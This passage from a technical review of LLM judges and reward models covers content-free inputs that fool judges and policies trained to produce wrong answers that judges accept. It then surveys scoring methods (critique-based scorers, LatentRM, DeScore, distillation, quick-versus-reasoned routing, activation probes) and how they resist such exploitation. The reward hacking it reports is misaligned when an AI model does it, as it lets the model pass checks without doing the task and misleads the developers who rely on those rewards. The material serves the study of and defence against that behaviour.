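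They then tried ten such inputs, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock phrases, on a range of judges. On average, GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. OpenAI's o1, which does hidden reasoning before it answers, still accepted them 6.0% of the time on average, and accepted the most effective phrase 37.3% of the time on school mathematics.

For four open models, the paper compared a prompt that asked for an immediate verdict with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. This is the most direct comparison of attack success with and without written reasoning, although the reasoning version also took a majority vote of five samples. The table gives the average percentage of content-free responses accepted, first without reasoning and then with it. Three entries are recalculated from the paper's individual results.

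| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 59.0 → 30.8 |
| General reasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| High-school competition mathematics (MATH) | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
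| Olympiad-level mathematics (AIME) | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

Reasoning reduced the acceptance rate in 12 of the 20 cases and raised it in eight. It made Qwen2.5-7B worse on every dataset, raising its acceptance rate on school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%. Voting, which amplifies a judge's usual verdict, can't easily explain a jump that large.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that some judges solve the problem themselves and approve the response because their own answer matches the reference answer, without checking the response. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge nothing to solve, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate without reasoning fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics. The same mistake could explain the pattern in the table. Reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to solve the problem, so it would do the most harm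 on easy mathematics, where the judge's answer usually matches the reference, and less on Olympiad problems, where it usually doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues fixed this flaw by training judges that give an immediate verdict, without reasoning first. They used 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, which they labeled as incorrect. The original Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the content-free responses. Training on the graded responses alone reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the opening sentences reduced it to 0.1%, with almost no change in agreement with human graders. When Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty response in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one of them. xVerify, a 0.5B judge trained for checking answers, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Developers can apparently fix this flaw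 with suitable training data, but persuasive wrong answers are harder to collect in advance.

### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether reasoning helps against persuasive wrong answers. A Qwen3-4B model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so that there would be plenty of errors to exploit. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model could reason normally while answering, it was right far more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

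The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that weren't used in the training. A Llama judge's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. A separate run used the unanimous verdict of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges as the reward, but the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

The share of wrong answers the judge accepted depended heavily on what it had to do before its verdict. When Zhou told it to recompute the answer and reject the response if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the response, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the response in both cases. This is probably because a judge asked only to recompute follows the response's steps and reproduces the error.

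A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer has a limit on its errors:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems.

A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason, so it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. With the recompute prompt it accepted 71.9%, which suggests that the response had influenced its supposedly independent calculation.

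Zhou also used independent solving as the training reward, hiding the response from the judge until the judge had its own answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over the whole experiment. The method prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics barely changed. In a repeat with a Gemma policy, the independent solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge for up to 256, so some of the solver's advantage there may come from the extra computation.

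Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 candidate programs and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the share of selected programs that passed the tests. Writing a solution first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

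It also needs an answer that a program can compare. GPT-4.1 wrote its own answers to Arena-Hard's hard prompts before judging responses to them, but two good responses to an open-ended request can differ in almost every word. GPT-4.1 therefore still had to decide which response was better, and the policy's text could influence that decision.

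## Numerical scorers that use or absorb reasoning

Several methods try to combine the finely graded score of a scalar reward model with the written checking of a generative judge. Some have the model write a rationale, then use a numerical layer to compute the score from it. This replaces only the written verdict, so it still requires the computation for reasoning. Others use reasoning in training but deploy a scorer that writes nothing. This avoids that computation, but works only if the scorer can learn to do in one pass what took the reasoning judge hundreds of tokens.

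### Scoring from the model's own critique

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, put two output layers on the same Llama 3 model. The language layer writes a critique of a response. The numerical layer then reads the prompt, the response and the critique, and outputs a reward. Training had three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B wrote critiques of the training responses, and the smaller model learned to imitate them.
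2. The smaller model wrote its own critiques of the same responses, which replaced the originals.
3. The researchers added the numerical layer and trained the whole model on L<sub>preference</sub> + λ · L<sub>critique</sub>. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the two rewards, and the second preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

On RewardBench, the 8B and 70B models were 4.65 and 5.84 percentage points more accurate than scalar models trained on the same preferences. When the models picked the best of 16 responses, the gains in win rate were only 1.84 and 0.89 points. Some of the improvement may come from the 405B model's critiques, which the scalar models were not trained on.

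When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second step and trained the numerical layer on the 405B model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. The 8B model lost more than it had gained from critiques, so it would have done better without them. The numerical layer had learned to rely on better critiques than it would get in use.

Averaging the reward over up to 16 critiques helped only in RewardBench's Reasoning category, and by at most 0.70 points. Within that category, only responses of one or two sentences benefited consistently. Averaging may help less here than it does with judges that write whole-number scores, because a numerical layer's scores rarely tie.

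*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from other models to a reward model's input and found that the results depended heavily on the quality of the critiques. For a 7B LLaMA reward model, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques by Llama 2 7B lowered it to 43.1%. This reward model was poor without critiques, getting only 20% of ordinary chat pairs right. The method also needs another model to write a critique each time the reward model scores a response. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* uses no outside model, even in training. Its reward model generates critiques, filters out the poor ones, and learns to predict both the critiques and the reward.

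### LatentRM

These methods train a model to write good critiques, on the assumption that good critiques will help the numerical layer. LatentRM, the method in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), instead rewards a rationale according to how much it helps that layer. It treats the rationale as a *latent variable*, an intermediate quantity that the training data doesn't contain.

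LatentRM uses two networks that both start as copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The *generator* reads x, a prompt with all its candidate responses, and writes a rationale z containing a rubric, plus an evaluation and a score for each response. The *scorer* reads x and z and produces its own score for each response from its internal state just before the generator's score for that response. It therefore can't copy that score, although it can read the generator's scores for earlier responses in the list.

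The training label y is the correct ranking of the responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, turns the scorer's numbers into a probability for that ranking:

p(y | x, z) = Π<sub>i</sub> exp(s<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j≥i</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>),

where s<sub>1</sub> is the score of the best response, s<sub>2</sub> that of the second best, and so on. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the correct order, the probability is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

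Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the correct ranking across all the rationales the generator might write:

log p(y | x) = log E<sub>z</sub>[p(y | x, z)].

This is hard to optimize directly, so Lee and colleagues maximize

E<sub>z</sub>[log p(y | x, z)].

By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is never greater than the logarithm of their average. The average log probability of the correct ranking across rationales is therefore a lower bound on log p(y | x), and raising it raises the minimum value that log p(y | x) can take. Suppose the generator writes one of two rationales with equal probability, and the scorer gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.3 after the other. The average probability is 0.6, whose logarithm is −0.51, while the average of the two logarithms is −0.65.

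If both rationales had led to a probability of 0.6, both quantities would be −0.51. Given the same average probability, the objective therefore favors a generator whose rationales lead to similar scores. It also heavily penalizes any rationale that leaves the scorer confidently wrong.

The usual way to get a tighter bound is to train another network that writes rationales after seeing the correct ranking. Lee and colleagues rejected this because of the extra compute, and because the network might learn to justify any label it was given.

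At each step, the generator writes eight rationales per prompt, and training updates both networks. The scorer's update raises log p(y | x, z) for those rationales, as in ordinary supervised learning. For the generator, each rationale earns a reward of log p(y | x, z), and its advantage is that reward minus the average for the prompt. This example has four rationales about one pair of responses:

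| Probability of the correct ranking | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a reward of 1 or −1 for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.42 | −1.5 |

If the reward depends only on the verdict, the first three rationales receive the same reward, although the first greatly increased the scorer's confidence in the right answer.

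### How much LatentRM adds

Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with three other models built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The scalar model scores each response on its own. The generative model writes its scores and is rewarded in training according to their rank correlation with the correct ranking. The jointly trained model has a generator and a scorer like LatentRM's, but its generator is rewarded for the scores it writes. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, on held-out data.

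| Model | All | General | Mathematics | Science and code | Safety | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.929 | 0.807 |
| Generative | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.541 | 0.470 | 0.758 | 0.702 |
| Jointly trained | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 0.662 | 0.685 | 0.712 | 0.850 | 0.887 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the generative model came from having a numerical layer read the rationale, which raised the correlation by 0.118. LatentRM's new objective added another 0.006, which could easily be chance because each result comes from a single training run.

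The scalar model was the best on safety. Each safety prompt had two responses, so tau equals twice the accuracy minus one if there are no ties. By that formula, the scalar model ranked 96.5% of the pairs correctly and LatentRM 92.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that LatentRM did worse on safety because general chat and mathematics made up 70% of its training data.

The comparison with the scalar model does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the scalar model saw one response at a time while the other models saw the whole list. Part of their advantage may come from comparing responses side by side. Lee and colleagues also removed the 40% of their data that simple surface features predicted best before setting aside the test items, which left fewer items on which a scalar model could do well by using shortcuts.

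The scalar model fell further behind on new distributions. The table shows accuracy in percent. In RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, the correct response has the plainer style.

| Model | RM-Bench | Easy | Hard | PPE correctness | PPE mathematics | PPE instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Generative | 81.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 52.3 |
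| Jointly trained | 81.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 71.9 | 92.2 | 56.3 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 55.4 |

Style made a 25-point difference to the scalar model's accuracy but only a 2-point difference to LatentRM's. The list format may have helped here too, because LatentRM was given the plain and elaborate versions of each response together. But it can't be the main reason, because the generative model was given the same lists and its accuracy still differed by 20 points between Easy and Hard before reinforcement learning.

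Instruction following was the exception, with the scalar model 8.7 points ahead of LatentRM. Reinforcement learning also lowered the generative model's overall PPE accuracy from 67.2% to 64.0%, which accounts for part of the jointly trained model's 8-point lead over it on PPE.

Lee and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model for 100 steps and used Qwen3.7-plus to compare the results. After adjustment for length, the LatentRM policy won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar model's policy, 56.9% against the starting model, 52.0% against the jointly trained model's policy, and 51.5% against the generative model's policy. Each pairing had about 1,000 comparisons, for a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the last two results are close to a draw. The runs were also short compared with Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, where the most effective reward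 hacking appeared only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the generator's written scores favored the wrong response, LatentRM's scorer often still ranked the responses correctly, and did so more often than the jointly trained scorer. This suggests that LatentRM's scorer does more than repeat the conclusion of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues think this happens because training pushes their generator to write a rationale that the scorer can use, but not to write correct scores.

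### A scorer that can tolerate a bad rationale

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to videos that AI models generate from text prompts. Its reward model, DeScore, is based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts video input. After the model writes a rationale, the software appends a special token, and a numerical layer converts the model's internal state at that token into a reward.

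DeScore gives two reasons for preferring a numerical layer to a written score. First, ordinary next-token training treats scores as unrelated categories, so if the right score is 5, it penalizes a 4 about as much as a 1. The Bradley-Terry loss acts on the numbers directly. Second, when a written score and its rationale share one reward, the reward doesn't show which was at fault. DeScore trains the rationale with GRPO and the numerical layer with the Bradley-Terry loss.

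The first stage of training also hides the rationale at random, so the scorer sometimes has only the video and the prompt. Wang and colleagues had kept only training rationales that agreed with the human label. If the rationale were always visible, a scorer could do perfectly in training by copying its conclusion, even though some rationales would be wrong in use.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column uses 1,469 pairs similar to the training data, and the other two use outside benchmarks with ties excluded.

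| Version | Similar pairs | GenAI | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: no rationale | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| First stage: rationale | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| First stage: rationale, sometimes hidden | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Generative model with a written score | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Both stages, but second stage trains only the rationale | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| Full DeScore | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

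The 14.6-point difference between the first and last rows overstates the benefit of reasoning. DeScore had a second stage of training that the score-only version lacked, and that stage included rationales written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within the first stage, adding rationales raised accuracy on similar pairs by 2.7 points, and hiding some of them added another 4.1. DeScore's numerical layer and training method added 5.1 points compared with a written score.

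In the fifth row, the second stage changed the rationales without also training the numerical layer, and accuracy on VideoGen-Bench was 12 points lower than with the full method. The layer no longer suited the rationales, which is the same problem Ankner and colleagues had found with the 405B model's critiques. LatentRM avoids this by updating both networks on the same fresh rationales.

DeScore's training also rewards long rationales. The paper describes a length reward that discourages both very short and very long rationales, but the formula gives the full reward to any rationale of 2,000 tokens or more, so it penalizes only short ones.

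### Training on verdicts and discarding the reasoning

All these models still write a rationale for every score. A developer can avoid this through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. In the simplest version, a reasoning judge grades many responses, and the developer trains a second model on the verdicts alone, so that it learns to give them immediately.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, did this with Llama 2 70B as both teacher and student. The teacher answered unlabeled questions with a slow method that wrote intermediate text. They discarded that text and trained the student to produce the final answer directly. To filter out unreliable answers, they either sampled several and kept the majority answer, or kept a question only if its answer stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options.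 The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer on three tasks other than judging.

| Task | Immediate answer | Slow method | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| Trivia with a biased opinion in the prompt | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |

The distilled model kept nearly all of the slow method's accuracy on coin flips and exceeded it on the other two tasks, while using 39% to 62% fewer tokens. A student can outperform its teacher because it learns from majority answers, which are more reliable than single ones. But not all of the gain came from reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own immediate answers, filtered the same way, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5% on the last-letter task but did not improve on coin flips.

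Yu and colleagues also distilled a judge that used Branch-Solve-Merge, a method that plans an evaluation, splits it across several calls to the model and merges the results. The student wrote only a label, yet they found that it agreed with human preferences more often than its teacher did in all eight categories of MT-Bench.

Distillation failed on complex mathematics problems, where the model still needed to write out its reasoning. The MT-Bench result is consistent with this, even though that benchmark includes mathematics and coding, because Llama 2 was a weak judge of both and its student had little careful checking to reproduce. A current reasoning judge would be much harder to match. Guo, Chi and colleagues' immediate judge also fell well behind in mathematics and code, although it learned from preference labels rather than from a reasoning judge.

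High agreement with its teacher isn't enough to make a distilled scorer safe to use as a reward, either. Policies hacked Liu and colleagues' score-only judges even though those judges agreed closely with their teacher.

### Training on averaged scores or on rationales

A single verdict per item discards the judge's uncertainty. A developer can instead sample n rationales from the teacher, read the score distribution after each and average them:

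p̄(s) = (1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> p(s | x, r<sub>k</sub>).

The student, whose own distribution is q, then learns to minimize

−Σ<sub>s</sub> p̄(s) · log q(s | x),

which is lowest when q equals p̄. Take the earlier example of a response with a subtle fault that 60% of rationales identify. Across many rationales, the score is 2 with probability 0.54, 3 with 0.06, 4 with 0.36 and 5 with 0.04, and the mean is 2.9. A majority vote would label this response 2. A student that learned the full distribution would give a mean of 2.9 in one pass, while the teacher would need many rationales to estimate it. The developer pays for those rationales only once, during training.

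If the developer can generate only one rationale per item, training on its score leads to the same target on average, but with more noise. Filtering for agreement changes the target because it removes the items on which the teacher's rationales conflict, so the student rarely learns to be unsure. The filter that helped Yu and colleagues' student on questions with one right answer could therefore harm the calibration of a distilled judge.

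The formula describes what the student should learn but doesn't guarantee that the student can learn it. If finding the fault takes ten steps of arithmetic, the student may be unable to distinguish this response from similar ones without a fault in a single pass, and it will then learn an average over both.

The rationale can also be an additional training target. The model learns to give a score and then write the teacher's rationale, with a loss of L<sub>score</sub> + λ · L<sub>rationale</sub>. In use, it stops after the score. Learning to explain a score is meant to improve the internal state from which the model computes it. Ankner and colleagues use a loss of the same form, but their numerical layer takes the critique as input, so their model must still write the critique before scoring.

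An ablation in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gives some reason for doubt. They trained Qwen3 models to choose between two responses immediately, then used reinforcement learning to train the same models to reason first. The table gives the accuracy of the 8B model's immediate choices before and after it learned to reason.

| Benchmark | Immediate, before | Immediate, after | With reasoning |
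|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.8 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 80.1 | 80.2 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench | 64.4 | 65.1 | 72.4 |

Learning to reason made almost no difference to the immediate choices, although both modes use the same weights. The test isn't decisive, because the reinforcement learning didn't reward better immediate choices. Training on explicit rationales, or distilling the reasoned verdicts back into the first token, might do more.

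Training the 8B model on immediate choices first did raise its later accuracy with reasoning, by 1.7 to 4.8 points. The 4B model gained 14.3 points on JudgeBench, partly because the version without this training often failed to give a definite verdict.

Because DeScore's scorer was trained with rationales randomly masked, a developer could test the same question simply by skipping the rationale at inference and measuring how much accuracy falls. The score-only version in the ablation is a different case because it was trained without rationales.

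### Reasoning only when the quick choice is unsure

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues published a model that combines the two modes. It always makes a quick choice first, and reasons only if that choice looks unreliable. The quick choice comes from the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B" at the first token rather than from a separate numerical layer, but it takes about as much compute as using one.

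Part of its training loss is −log(p(A) + p(B)), which pushes the model to put its probability on the two labels. This should reduce the problem Villuri and colleagues found with forced readings, where a judge had not been about to give a verdict.

The switching rule uses two measures of confidence. The first is the gap between the labels:

C<sub>I</sub> = |p(A) − p(B)|.

The second depends on the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B:

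C<sub>T</sub> = average of −log p(token).

C<sub>T</sub> is low when those tokens have a noticeable share of the probability. The model reasons if C<sub>I</sub> and C<sub>T</sub> are both below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training items where the quick choice was correct.

Suppose p(A) is 0.62, p(B) is 0.35, and the other 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.0015. Then C<sub>I</sub> is 0.27 and C<sub>T</sub> is 6.5. With made-up thresholds of 0.8 and 10, the model would reason. The software starts the reasoning by adding the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to treat as a signal to think. The software can reuse its earlier computation on the prompt and the responses.

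The table compares the modes. Savings are relative to reasoning on every item.

| Model and benchmark | Quick only | Reasoning only | Combined | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RewardBench | 85.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 31.2% |
| 4B, RM-Bench | 77.7 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 19.9% |
| 4B, JudgeBench | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 6.5% |
| 8B, RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% |
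| 8B, JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% |

The average saving was 19.2% for the 4B model and 22.5% for the 8B model, with almost no change in accuracy. The 8B model's average waiting time fell by 27.1%. These savings are modest, given that a quick choice took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds, because the rule sent 61% of the items to the slow mode. It saved the least on JudgeBench, where the items are hard and quick choices seldom have high confidence.

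The caution did prevent errors. Of the 5,687 quick choices that the rule accepted, 214 (3.8%) were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those. The rule sent about 96% of correctable errors to the slow mode, while picking 61% of the items at random would have caught 61% of them.

Wu and colleagues see room for better routing because the two modes make different mistakes. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the quick verdict on 25.7% of items and spoiled it on 18.1%. A perfect router would have been right on 90.3% of items, but this figure is weak evidence of what a real router could achieve. The quick mode was wrong on 35.4% of items and the slow mode on 27.9%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 9.9% and at least one would be right on 90.1%. A router can approach the 90.3% figure only if it can observe something that indicates which mode is right on a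 given item.

The combined 8B model averaged 84.3% over the three benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of the same size and family, averaged 83.2% without generating any text. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 20 million annotated examples, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000. Reasoning may therefore be most useful to developers who can't get that much preference data.

### Preference signals in judges' activations

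A scorer that writes nothing can only use information that the model computes in one pass. In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram tested in *Opening LLM Judges* whether judges compute more than their immediate verdicts show. They trained probes to predict human preferences from the internal activations of 50 open-weight judges.

Their main result is for the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the responses, agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes agreed 84.6% of the time. But always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9%, so the probes could have done well just by detecting length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The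 activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect, but the 84.6% score greatly overstates how much.

The judges apparently did not reason first. Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict from the probabilities of the verdict tokens after a single pass, with no step for writing a rationale. Their judges included QwQ-32B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which normally think before they answer. The 45.6% therefore measures verdicts that the judges were forced to give immediately. One judge, a 24B Mistral model, answered in the expected format only 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning. A fairer test of what judges fail to express would compare the probes with verdicts given after reasoning. Radharapu and colleagues, by contrast, applied their confidence probes after the judge's reasoning.

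Results on eight benchmarks show where the probes helped. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only response length.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy items | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
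| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The gains were largest where length alone predicted the human label. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend checking this before training a probe, and using one only when the length classifier scores above about 75%. This advice is risky for reward models, because a probe trained on data where shorter responses are usually better may learn to prefer short responses, and a policy would exploit that preference. The probes also transferred poorly. When trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, a probe beat the judge's verdict in only one of eight attempts.

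On LLMBar, a 1.5B policy chose the better response in 46.3% of test pairs when trained on verdict labels, 78.7% when trained on labels from probes, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and because they came from the same benchmark as the training data, a policy that had learned to prefer short responses would also have scored well.

When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes gave no advantage. The researchers had predicted this because, with only one answer, there is no length or position to compare. But the judges' own scores in these tests had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.006 and 0.013), so the probes may have failed only because these judges couldn't grade the answers, which were in Indian languages.

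JudgeBench is the best test of whether a probe can replace reasoning, because its items require checking and length is a weak clue to the better response. The probes scored only 0.3 points higher than the verdicts on it, and not far above chance. Wu and colleagues' 8B judge scored 65.1% on the same benchmark when it chose immediately and 72.4% when it reasoned first.
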